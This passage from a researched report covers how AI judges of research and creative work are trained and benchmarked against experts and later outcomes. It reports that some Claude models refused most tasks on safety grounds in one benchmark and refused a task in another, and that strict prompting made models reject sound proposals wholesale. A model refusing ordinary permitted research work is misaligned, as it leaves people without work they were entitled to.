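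| Gemma trained on all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma trained only on "would improve the story" | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

The model trained on a single reward did best on every question, even at finding the biggest problem. The reward model for finding the biggest problem agreed least with human ratings, so including it may have added more noise than guidance. Gemma had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, before any of this training.

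Nobody revised a story using the critiques, so the fourth column records the raters' predictions about whether the advice would help. The reward also had no component for accuracy, so a false complaint could score well if it was specific and came with a clear suggestion. However, the raters gave the lowest overall score to only 2.8% of the critiques from the model trained on all three rewards.

### When experts can't explain themselves

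One objection to rubrics is that much expert judgement is tacit. A referee may see at once that a pitch is too vague but not be able to explain where vagueness begins. Whatever the referee can't state will be missing from the comments, and so from any rubric based on them.

Ye and Benton's results show how little written criteria can convey. The expert's instructions for judging stories described its tastes, including a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophising. The weaker grader had the same instructions but applied them differently, and training on its scores recovered only 8% of the gap. Gong and colleagues found that management judges did better when fine-tuned directly on journal tiers than when trained to reason first, which also fits the objection.

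A natural solution is to keep examples with the rubric, as Yoshida and colleagues do. The criterion about informal language is easier to apply when the reviewer's objection to "groundbreaking" appears beneath it. An example can also preserve something the reviewer noticed but the rubric's author missed.

The evidence for this reply is mixed. Yoshida and colleagues found that a model given the three most similar past comments but no rubric averaged 3.97, compared with 4.66 for the first rubric, but they didn't test the rubric without its examples. Ye and Benton put five complete examples of the expert's grading into the weaker grader's prompt, and the writer exploited this grader faster than one with a rubric. Examples chosen separately for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gap, the same as rubrics, but such examples didn't help with experiment plans. Fine-tuning on thousands of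 critiques did work reliably. A few examples beside each criterion may make a rubric clearer, but they probably can't replace the large body of cases behind an expert's judgement.

### Edits as preference pairs

People who can't explain what is wrong with a sentence can often fix it. Suppose an author's draft begins, "This study will explore various factors relating to the communication of negative information," and an editor changes it to "Why do staff hide bad news from a new manager?" A developer can treat the two versions as a preference pair, with the edited version preferred, and train a reward model on it using the Bradley-Terry loss.

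Both versions in a pair like this describe the same study by the same author, so a judge can't learn to prefer one because of its subject or the author's reputation, as it could with journal tiers. It has to use the changes the editor chose to make.

But an edited version usually contains several changes, which may not be equally important. The editor might have corrected a serious error in one sentence and replaced "whilst" with "while" in another. A developer could make a separate before-and-after pair for each change, but the editor never approved a version with only that change, and such a version might not make sense. Some changes have nothing to do with quality, such as cuts to meet a word limit. If most edits shorten the text, a judge may learn to prefer short pitches.

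Good revision data is also hard to get. Stahl and colleagues avoided methods that depend on it, partly because the data earlier researchers used isn't public. Developers can instead make a finished text worse. The original is presumably the better version, and a program can produce as many pairs as the developer wants. One collection in Stahl and colleagues' study contains stories that other researchers had damaged by translating them into another language and back, or by swapping or deleting sentences.

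But artificial damage may be too easy to spot. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared better with the other models when criticising the damaged stories than when criticising the originals, whose weaknesses were subtler. A judge trained only on pairs of original and damaged stories might learn to notice when a sentence is missing but overlook dull writing.

### Inferring an aim from a demonstration

A demonstration usually records what an expert did but not the alternatives. Imitation learning copies the recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Li, Xu and colleagues used to derive their endogenous reward, estimates the expert's aim from those actions. A system with the correct aim could apply it in situations the expert never faced, and might even pursue it better than the expert did.

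A common version assumes that people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their aims:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

Here s is the situation, a is the expert's action, and Q(s, a) is again the total reward expected from that action, which depends on the reward the learner is testing. β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the expert almost always picks the best action. The learner searches for the reward that gives the recorded actions the highest probability.

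With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, though, the sum runs over every action b the expert could have taken. An editor who rewrites an opening sentence could have written thousands of others, so the learner has to generate plausible alternatives itself.

A small example shows why one record can fit many aims. Suppose that an editor always picks the pitch with the higher value of

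w × originality + (1 − w) × feasibility

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on originality. The editor makes two choices.

| Pitch chosen | Pitch passed over | Weights that explain the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originality 4, feasibility 2 | Originality 2, feasibility 3 | w above 0.33 |
| Originality 3, feasibility 4 | Originality 5, feasibility 1 | w below 0.60 |

Any weight w between 0.33 and 0.60 is consistent with both choices. A well-chosen third case would narrow the range. For example, if the editor picked a pitch with scores of 5 and 2 over one with scores of 3 and 4, w would have to be above 0.5.

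Other ambiguities remain even with more choices of the same kind. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero for everything. The formula above rules out a zero reward when choices are consistent, because it predicts random choices in that case. But doubling the reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether an editor is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

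Different aims can also lead to the same choices. If the most original pitches at a journal usually come from famous universities, the editor's choices may fit a preference for originality and a preference for prestige equally well. Similarly, an editor who rejects every survey may dislike surveys or wrongly believe that they can never provide useful evidence. A system that treats this false belief as an aim will keep rejecting surveys even after the editor has corrected the belief.

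A comment can sometimes settle such questions immediately. If the editor had written "I'd take this if the survey followed people over time", the learner would know that the editor didn't object to surveys in general. Demonstrations are therefore more informative when the record also includes what people said while they worked.

### Companies collecting records of work

AI companies are now trying to obtain records of this kind. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese report on the sale of failed companies' chat logs, illustrates their appeal with a routine login problem. A support ticket records that an employee can't log in, engineers discuss the cause in a Slack thread, an email gives the solution, and the code history shows the change they made. The finished code alone would show only the last step. The thread might also include fixes that the engineers considered and rejected,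 with their reasons.

Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) reports that the data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of the startup Warmly, whose founder refused. It also reports that data brokers have offered other companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million.

The largest known purchase is of internal data from Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt airline that stopped flying in May 2026. Google outbid Mercor for the data with an offer of $10 million, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Early counts found 100 million emails and 500 million messages. A later court filing put the number of emails at about 1.9 billion, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds.

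OpenAI has asked contractors for files from their past and current jobs, including both the original request and the finished work, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* describes the purpose as comparing models with professionals.

Some companies record people while they work. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's programme to capture their keystrokes and mouse movements. Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. It hasn't disclosed whether it trained any models on the recordings. The startup Memories.ai pays gig workers to film themselves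 doing physical work, and Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) reports that its customers include three leading AI laboratories.

Less is public about research logs. The clearest case is still Anthropic's use of its own researchers' detours to test its models.

Much of the demand for office records comes from developers who want to train agents to complete tasks rather than to judge work. Surge AI, for example, uses company archives to build simulated workplaces where agents can practise. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, no company has published a test of whether real archives work better than the alternatives.

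Many of these archives also come from companies that failed. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the people in the record mostly chose well, so a model trained on a failed startup's messages could learn the judgement that contributed to the failure. Businesses fail for many reasons, though, and a bankrupt airline may have had excellent engineers. To tell a company's good decisions from its bad ones, a developer would need to know how each turned out.

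## How is a model's judgement measured against that of experts?

To test a judge trained on referees' comments or editors' changes, developers usually give the same work to the judge and to experts and compare their answers. Which of several measures is right for the comparison depends on what the judge has to decide.

| Measure | When it is useful | Score from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise accuracy | The judge picks the better of two items | 50% |
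| Rank correlation | The judge puts several items in order | 0 |
| Kappa or alpha | Some answers are much more common than others, or raters saw different items | About 0 |
| Calibration error | Somebody has to decide which verdicts to rely on | 0 if the judge always states 50% confidence |

Rank correlation extends pairwise accuracy to longer lists. To calculate Kendall's tau, a common version, take the number of pairs that the model and the experts put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. Four pitches make six pairs, so a model that reverses one of our editor's preferences has a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1.

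*PixelBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as a judge of pixel art. The model scored twelve images per task, one at a time, and the paper compared the resulting ranking with the consensus of ten people, using a version of tau that allows for ties. Tau was 0.53. With a rubric and a reference image it was 0.56, which is equivalent to ordering about 78% of pairs as the consensus did.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common. If two referees each reject 90% of pitches at random, they will agree 82% of the time, mostly because both reject. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

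κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce, and is zero when they agree no more than chance predicts. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), three people compared each of 160 pairs of images. All three gave the same answer for 73.8% of the pairs, which means that any two people agreed 82% of the time on average. The reported kappa of 0.69 implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it works with any number of raters, even if each rated only some of the items, and can count near misses as partial agreement.

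Calibration error, which Gong and colleagues used for their journal judges, is only useful alongside accuracy. A judge that gives each item in every pair a 50% chance can be perfectly calibrated without helping an editor choose between them.

The result also depends on whether experts score items individually or compare them directly. In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight experts judge images both ways. The rankings from the scores matched the same experts' direct comparisons poorly, and the experts agreed with each other more when comparing directly.

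### Which way does the judge go wrong?

Anyone using a model to approve or reject work needs to know which mistakes it makes, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether the experiments in 1,099 machine-learning proposals could properly test their hypotheses. The proposals came from papers submitted to ICLR, with the results removed, and the labels came from reviewers' soundness scores.

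| | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Average accuracy on the two groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

The strict prompt told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. On average, they rejected more sound and unsound proposals alike, and barely improved at telling the two apart. GPT-5.4 went from approving 75% of the sound proposals to approving none. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with its average accuracy rising from about 63% to 69%.

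The reviewers had read complete papers, so their scores may partly reflect results that the models weren't given. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 65% of those the researchers considered unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study can't show how well a second researcher would have done.

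### The human ceiling

A perfect judge would score below 100% against experts' labels, because some of the labels are wrong. It is hard to know how many are wrong, but how often experts agree with each other gives a clue.

Suppose two raters each pick the better pitch with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

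a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If they agree 77% of the time, as Baig and colleagues estimate for their benchmark, p is about 0.87. Each rater is right 87% of the time. (As a check, both are right in about 75% of cases and both wrong in about 2%.)

If one of these raters supplies the labels, the other will score 77% and a judge that is always right will score 87%. So 77% is a typical expert's score, and a better judge can exceed it. A judge that scored 95% would probably have learned some of the labeller's mistakes.

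The calculation depends on both assumptions. Mistakes that the raters share increase agreement without making anyone more accurate. The raters may also differ in skill. Labels that are right 95% of the time and a second rater who is right 80% of the time would produce the same 77% agreement. The calculation also assumes that one pitch really is better, which isn't obvious when two experts value different things.

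### Anthropic's TASTE

Baig and colleagues faced an extreme form of these problems, because their researchers initially agreed only slightly more often than chance. They started from 93 research proposals written by people for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some of its own. For each of 45 questions, a system built on the same model wrote three new proposals, 135 in total.

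Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals, four to each question. They used a scale from 1, for a typical language model's idea, to 5, for an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The four first scored alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. To measure agreement, the team compared a researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in that researcher's discussion.

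| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
| --- | --- |
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |

Only discussion combined with strong confidence clearly beat chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and neither did averaging the two partners' original scores. The above-chance result comes from about 60 comparisons and was the best of several combinations, so it may be partly luck.

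The team required the two-point gap in scores and also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the original 166. This left 92 pairs. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team took one score from each of two researchers and checked which was higher. This gave the estimate of 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, according to Baig and colleagues' summary.

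They then had 19 models predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, did best, at 60%. Kimi K3 got 59%, Claude Opus 5 got 51%, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 48%. The lowest score was 41%.

Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. When it scored proposals one at a time, it improved from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

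One source of error was the question that prompted the proposals. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised its accuracy on those 18 pairs to 47%.

The way the team selected proposals may also have made the test harder for models than for people. Claude models first cut 80 candidates per question to three, which would have removed many of the weak proposals that a model could recognise. Later filters kept pairs on which a researcher had a strong preference, so the remaining differences are clear to at least one person.

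### Too little time and information?

Critics of the study argue that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which is about ten minutes per proposal. The models typically used no more than a few thousand tokens and could not look up earlier work.

The researchers' disagreements support this criticism. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 disagreements from transcripts of the discussions. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6%, both found it confusing, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier research. More time or a literature search might have resolved many of these. But more reading would not necessarily have settled the 23% that came from different expectations about what would work, or the 21% that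 came from different views about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

Another objection is that the labels came from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone. The models matched these labels less well than researchers who had also had a discussion. This doesn't show that the models would do worse than a researcher working alone, because agreement between researchers before discussion was close to chance.

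### What can 92 pairs show?

Even a good benchmark gives an imprecise score if it is small. The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent pairs is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Fable 5's score of 60% on 92 pairs has a standard error of 5.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about ten points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals and so aren't independent. Narrowing the interval to three points either way would take about 1,000 independent pairs.

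When researchers test many models, the highest score is also likely to include some luck. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. If every model had guessed independently, the expected standard deviation would be 5.2 points, and the best of the 19 would score about 60% on average. The scores alone are therefore no good reason to think any of the models can do the task.

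Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning, in both formats, is better evidence that it can. But the order of the models means little, because it reversed when the team asked for the models' own judgement instead of a prediction about a named researcher. Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

The gap between Fable 5's 60% and the researchers' 77% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends partly on four proposals that each appear ten times. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference of only about four pairs.

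One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model that shared this researcher's preferences would score well even if most of the field disagreed with them.

### Art, designs and food

Researchers have made similar comparisons in other fields. Feng and colleagues tested judgements of art, photographs and illustrations. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) studied AI-generated posters, logos and other designs, using a dataset of designers' preferences also called *TASTE*. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of which plant-based foods people would find most like the meat or dairy products they imitate.

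| Study | Guessing | One person | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baig and colleagues (safety proposals) | 50% | 77% | 60% |
| Feng and colleagues (images) | About 0.5% | 68.9% | 26.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues (designs) | 50% | About 60% | 54.3% off the shelf, 61.1% after training on the dataset |
| Thomas and colleagues (food) | 50% | 65.0% | 66.1% |

The image result looks much worse than the others partly because the scoring was so strict. A model had to identify both the best and the worst image in a set correctly in three different orders. With three images per set, about the average, a guesser would have a 1 in 216 chance of success. A model that was right 64% of the time in each order, with independent mistakes, would score about 26%. The labels were relatively dependable, since ten experts judged each of the 400 sets. The best model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a summary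 of a post by Feng and colleagues. Training also helped on this task. After fine-tuning on 2,000 expert examples, a model with 35 billion parameters performed nearly as well as one with 397 billion.

Models' results vary widely with the kind of visual judgement tested. In *AesCanvas* (2026), frontier models judged whether an image suited its context with up to 91.7% accuracy. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), models agreed moderately with professional designers about the overall look of software interfaces. But when the researchers added a flaw to an interface, the best model identified both the flaw's location and the design principle it violated only 24.7% of the time.

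For the design dataset, the human figure depends on how it is calculated. Five designers compared the outputs of four image generators, and Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling for a single designer at 74.1%. That is the average share of the five who voted with the majority, so each designer's own vote helps decide the majority they are judged against. Five people picking at random would average 69%. The dataset's published split of unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 votes allows a fairer calculation, which compares each designer with the other four and counts ties as half. By that measure, a designer is right about 60% of the time.

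The small model trained on the dataset scored 61.1%, so it did about as well as one designer. The off-the-shelf models did worse, partly because their choices depended on which image came first. Those models were open-weight models and specialised image scorers, so their results are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### When people barely agree

Agreement was lower still among the people who tasted the food. In the more than 21,000 ratings of 215 products that Thomas and colleagues used, alpha was only 0.077. But the whole panel's ranking was fairly reliable. The researchers compared rankings from separate halves of the panel and estimated that a model's pairwise accuracy could reach at most 82.5%.

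These results are compatible because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result from the theory of psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If we treat alpha as r, an average of four ratings has a reliability of 0.25, and an average of 100 has a reliability of 0.89. Each food had at least 100 ratings, but each proposal in Anthropic's study had only four. Averaging could not have helped nearly as much there, so the team had to look for preferences that were reliable without it.

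The best model combined Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the products' ingredients, nutrition and photographs. It did slightly better than the median taster on the same pairs. On all 935 pairs it scored 68.3%, about the same as a panel of two tasters. Tasters agree so little that beating one is a low standard, and the model remained well below the ceiling.

### Has the model seen the answers?

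A high score can also come from contamination, which means the test items or their answers were in the model's training data, so the model can answer from memory. The most direct safeguard is to test the model on work that appeared after its training data ends, as Tong and colleagues did with recent preprints.

Ho and colleagues tested models on proposals from ICLR 2026 whose papers were newer than the models' training data. The models approved 77.5% of the unsound proposals, compared with 73.9% in the full dataset. If remembering how papers were received had helped the models judge the older proposals, the difference would probably have been larger.

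A test of this kind is free of contamination only for models trained before it. Later models may have been trained on the papers, their reviews and articles about the benchmark. Publication dates can also be misleading, because authors often post a paper online months before a conference or journal publishes it.

Researchers can also hide the clues that would let a model recognise an item. Ho and colleagues masked method names and other identifying phrases, which changed the models' overall results by about one percentage point. Thomas and colleagues found that the model named specific products in its reasoning for about 12% of pairs, but was no more accurate on those pairs. Hiding the brands lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

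Contamination is a particular risk for general benchmarks that reuse questions from existing tests. Malik and colleagues (2026) instead collected new requests from people for *RewardBench 2*, which tests reward models on a range of skills. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the best of four answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

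By January 2026, the small specialised model CE-RM-4B had scored 76.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.9%, according to Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)*. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with how useful a reward model is for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. But the benchmark tests skills such as following precise instructions, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model would choose well between our editor's pitches.

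### A perfect copy of an expert

Even on a large, uncontaminated benchmark, a model can score well by learning the experts' habits. Baig and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave models examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments. Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, the highest in the study, but the models' explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. One model described a researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and based its prediction of the researcher's preference partly on that.

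Such a rule may be accurate, and a developer who wants to predict that researcher's scores should use it. But it doesn't help anyone find better research, and it would repeat any mistake the researcher makes regularly.

Suppose an expert picks the better of two pitches 87% of the time, and most of the mistakes come from undervaluing studies of why staff hide bad news. If a benchmark uses the expert's choices as labels, a model that copies all of them will score 100%, despite being wrong about the same 13% of pairs. A model that always picks the better pitch will score only 87%, so the benchmark will rank it below the copy.

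## Does the judgement hold up against what happens later?

Outcomes can show that a model judges better than experts do, which the experts' own labels can't. The model chooses first, then somebody does the work, and the result shows whether the choice was right. If a foundation paid for both of our editor's studies, it could compare the model's and the referees' predictions with the data.

*Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a collection of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, hides each outcome until the system under test has submitted its prediction. Comparisons between systems are limited, though, because Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds. As a result, only 28 of the 116 tasks have scores for all 13 set-ups.

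Outcomes also differ in how much they depend on human opinion. A program's measured accuracy hardly depends on it, but next year's publications depend on what people chose to work on and what reviewers accepted.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test called BrainBench, which paired 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal with altered versions that reported a different result. The 171 neuroscientists who took part picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time, and 15 language models averaged 81.4%. The researchers counted a model's choice as the version whose tokens it gave a higher probability on average.

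The models may not have needed much scientific foresight to do this. Authors write the background and methods of an abstract after they know the results, and they may emphasise whatever prepares the reader for those results. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the altered results, so they were using the rest of the abstract. They could have been reasoning from the methods to the result, or detecting that the altered sentences no longer fitted the rest of the text.

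Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, criticise BrainBench as easy because even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%. In their own test, the judge reads descriptions of two AI methods with the same goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety training, and predicts which one did better on most of the benchmarks in a published paper. The descriptions leave out all results. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it summaries of relevant earlier papers. It scored 77% on 1,585 test pairs in which at least one method was newer than its original training data.

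They describe general-purpose models as no better than random guessing at this task because the models scored around 50%. But as in Tong and colleagues' test, a model had to be right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% before fine-tuning, which could mean an ordinary accuracy from 52% to 76%. After fine-tuning, the range is 77% to 89%. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but part of the 25-point gain may come from the model answering more consistently across the two orders.

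The researchers also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 of the pairs, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each. A majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned system, a difference of seven pairs. Taking only the most accurate expert on each topic raised the human score to 60.0%, but this overstates the experts' accuracy because the researchers used the same pairs to identify the best ones.

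A paper's own method usually beats the older ones it is compared with, so a judge could do well here just by favouring the newer method. But Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy hardly depended on which method was newer. The system also stayed accurate when they added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of the losing methods. On unpublished ideas, it was right in 21 of 33 cases, which is encouraging but could be luck. As in Gong and colleagues' study of journal tiers, training the model to reason before it answered didn't work, and that version scored 48%.

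*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports the main finding using labels from public leaderboards. Small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models at predicting which idea would score higher. The researchers haven't yet shown that these predictions help anyone choose which ideas to pursue.

In the natural sciences, models without special training have no such lead. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that models predicted between 14% and 26% of experimental outcomes correctly, while experts predicted about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% regardless of their confidence. A laboratory could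 use the experts' predictions to skip some experiments, but it couldn't tell which of the models' predictions to rely on.

### Earlier results help more than longer reasoning

People who predict the results of experiments well have usually seen many similar ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether records of past experiments also help language models predict results. They collected 2,653 experiments on training or running AI systems, which together had used almost 172,000 hours of processor time. A model read a description of a proposed change, such as a new learning-rate schedule, and predicted how much it would improve the system.

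The researchers compared the predicted and actual rankings of the changes using Spearman's rank correlation. Across five research settings, access to earlier records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, they also compared the benefit of these records with the benefit of more reasoning.

| What the model had | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Low reasoning effort, no records | 0.609 |
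| Maximum reasoning effort, no records | 0.648 |
| Low reasoning effort, with records | 0.892 |

In that setting, the weakest of 13 models with records scored higher (0.638) than the strongest without them (0.621). Records from different settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

Similar past cases can also mislead. One of the systems already used a training method called Muon. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve this system, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, but the variant made it worse. The language model predicted this almost exactly, even without records, perhaps because it could take into account what the system already used.

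### Designing experiments on a fixed budget

In all these tests, somebody else had already designed the experiment. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, also tests the design. Its eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published an unused one. That task is to choose 500 million tokens from about ten times as much raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text as accurately as possible.

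The model under test acts as the Researcher and never writes experiment code. It describes each experiment in words, and a Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements it and reports the numbers. Other models check the messages between the two. They reject descriptions so vague that they leave research decisions to the Coder, and reports in which the Coder offers advice. The Researcher reads each report before designing the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed.

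Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same Coder and limits. They paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours first, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn define a researcher's taste by how much computing it saves. If the best expert needs all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 16, the model's compute multiplier is 40/16, or 2.5. If the model finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert had reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. They average the multipliers geometrically, so a model that is four times as fast as the expert on one task and a quarter as fast on another gets an average of 1. They compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 first and then convert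 the result into expert units, because a direct comparison ignores any progress a model makes after passing the expert's best score.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
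| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

The last column uses a scale on which a deliberately simple solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. Opus 5.5 saved more than half the computing but finished only 14% ahead. These results are compatible because progress slows late in a run, when a small improvement in the score may take many hours. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the model's multiplier. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

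The rate of progress depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Multipliers also varied greatly between tasks, so a different set of eight tasks could have produced different figures for any particular model.

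### Is saving compute the same as having taste?

The most serious objection to calling this taste is that no Researcher chooses its own problem. Jaffe and Sherburn include choosing interesting problems in their definition of research taste and acknowledge that TasteVal doesn't measure it. They call what it does measure "experimental" taste.

Each task also has a clear score that the Researcher can check after every attempt, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts hadn't attempted the harder versions, so the lower figure doesn't show that they would have beaten the model on them.

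Another objection is that a Researcher can use less computing just by trying well-known recipes in a sensible order. A model labelled 540 of the models' official submissions by novelty and found none with a structural component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published components and another 20% followed an existing recipe, so TasteVal may reward such work from both people and models.

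The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Interpreting results is part of what TasteVal is meant to measure, so a model can evidently offset weakness in one part of the job with strength in another.

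### Choosing a direction before the evidence arrives

TasteVal scores a whole series of experiments, which makes it hard to tell which decisions helped. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions, using records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning research. Suppose an agent is repairing a program that crashes. It could change the function that fails or the one that sends it bad data. Both look reasonable, and only later tests show that the first repair leaves other crashes in place.

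The benchmark, taste-bench, consists of 502 such forks. Some come from two attempts at the same task that started the same way and then diverged, one succeeding and the other failing. Others come from a single attempt in which the agent took one direction, ran into a failure, and finished the task by another route. In both cases, the tested model sees the work up to the fork and must choose between the two directions.

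A model first proposed 4,657 forks, and the researchers used several other models to filter them:

1. Each judge saw only the two options, without the preceding work. If every judge picked the right one, the researchers discarded the fork as too easy.
2. Each judge then read the full record, including the outcome. The researchers kept the fork only if every judge agreed that the label was right.

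About 11% survived. Two human reviewers also examined 100 of the forks, and 170 of their 172 clear judgements matched the labels. The reviewers had already read how each direction turned out, which is when the winning choice is most likely to seem obvious. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that the labels match the records than that anyone could have known at the time which direction would win.

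The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in both orders on 59.7% of the forks, compared with 25% for a coin flip. Accuracy depended on when the deciding evidence appeared. The 14 models averaged 62.3% when the work before the fork already contained a decisive fact, but 21.0% when the evidence required a completed check or substantial further work. Extra reasoning barely changed accuracy. The two models Pan and colleagues tested for this reasoned longest about the forks with the latest evidence, where they did worst.

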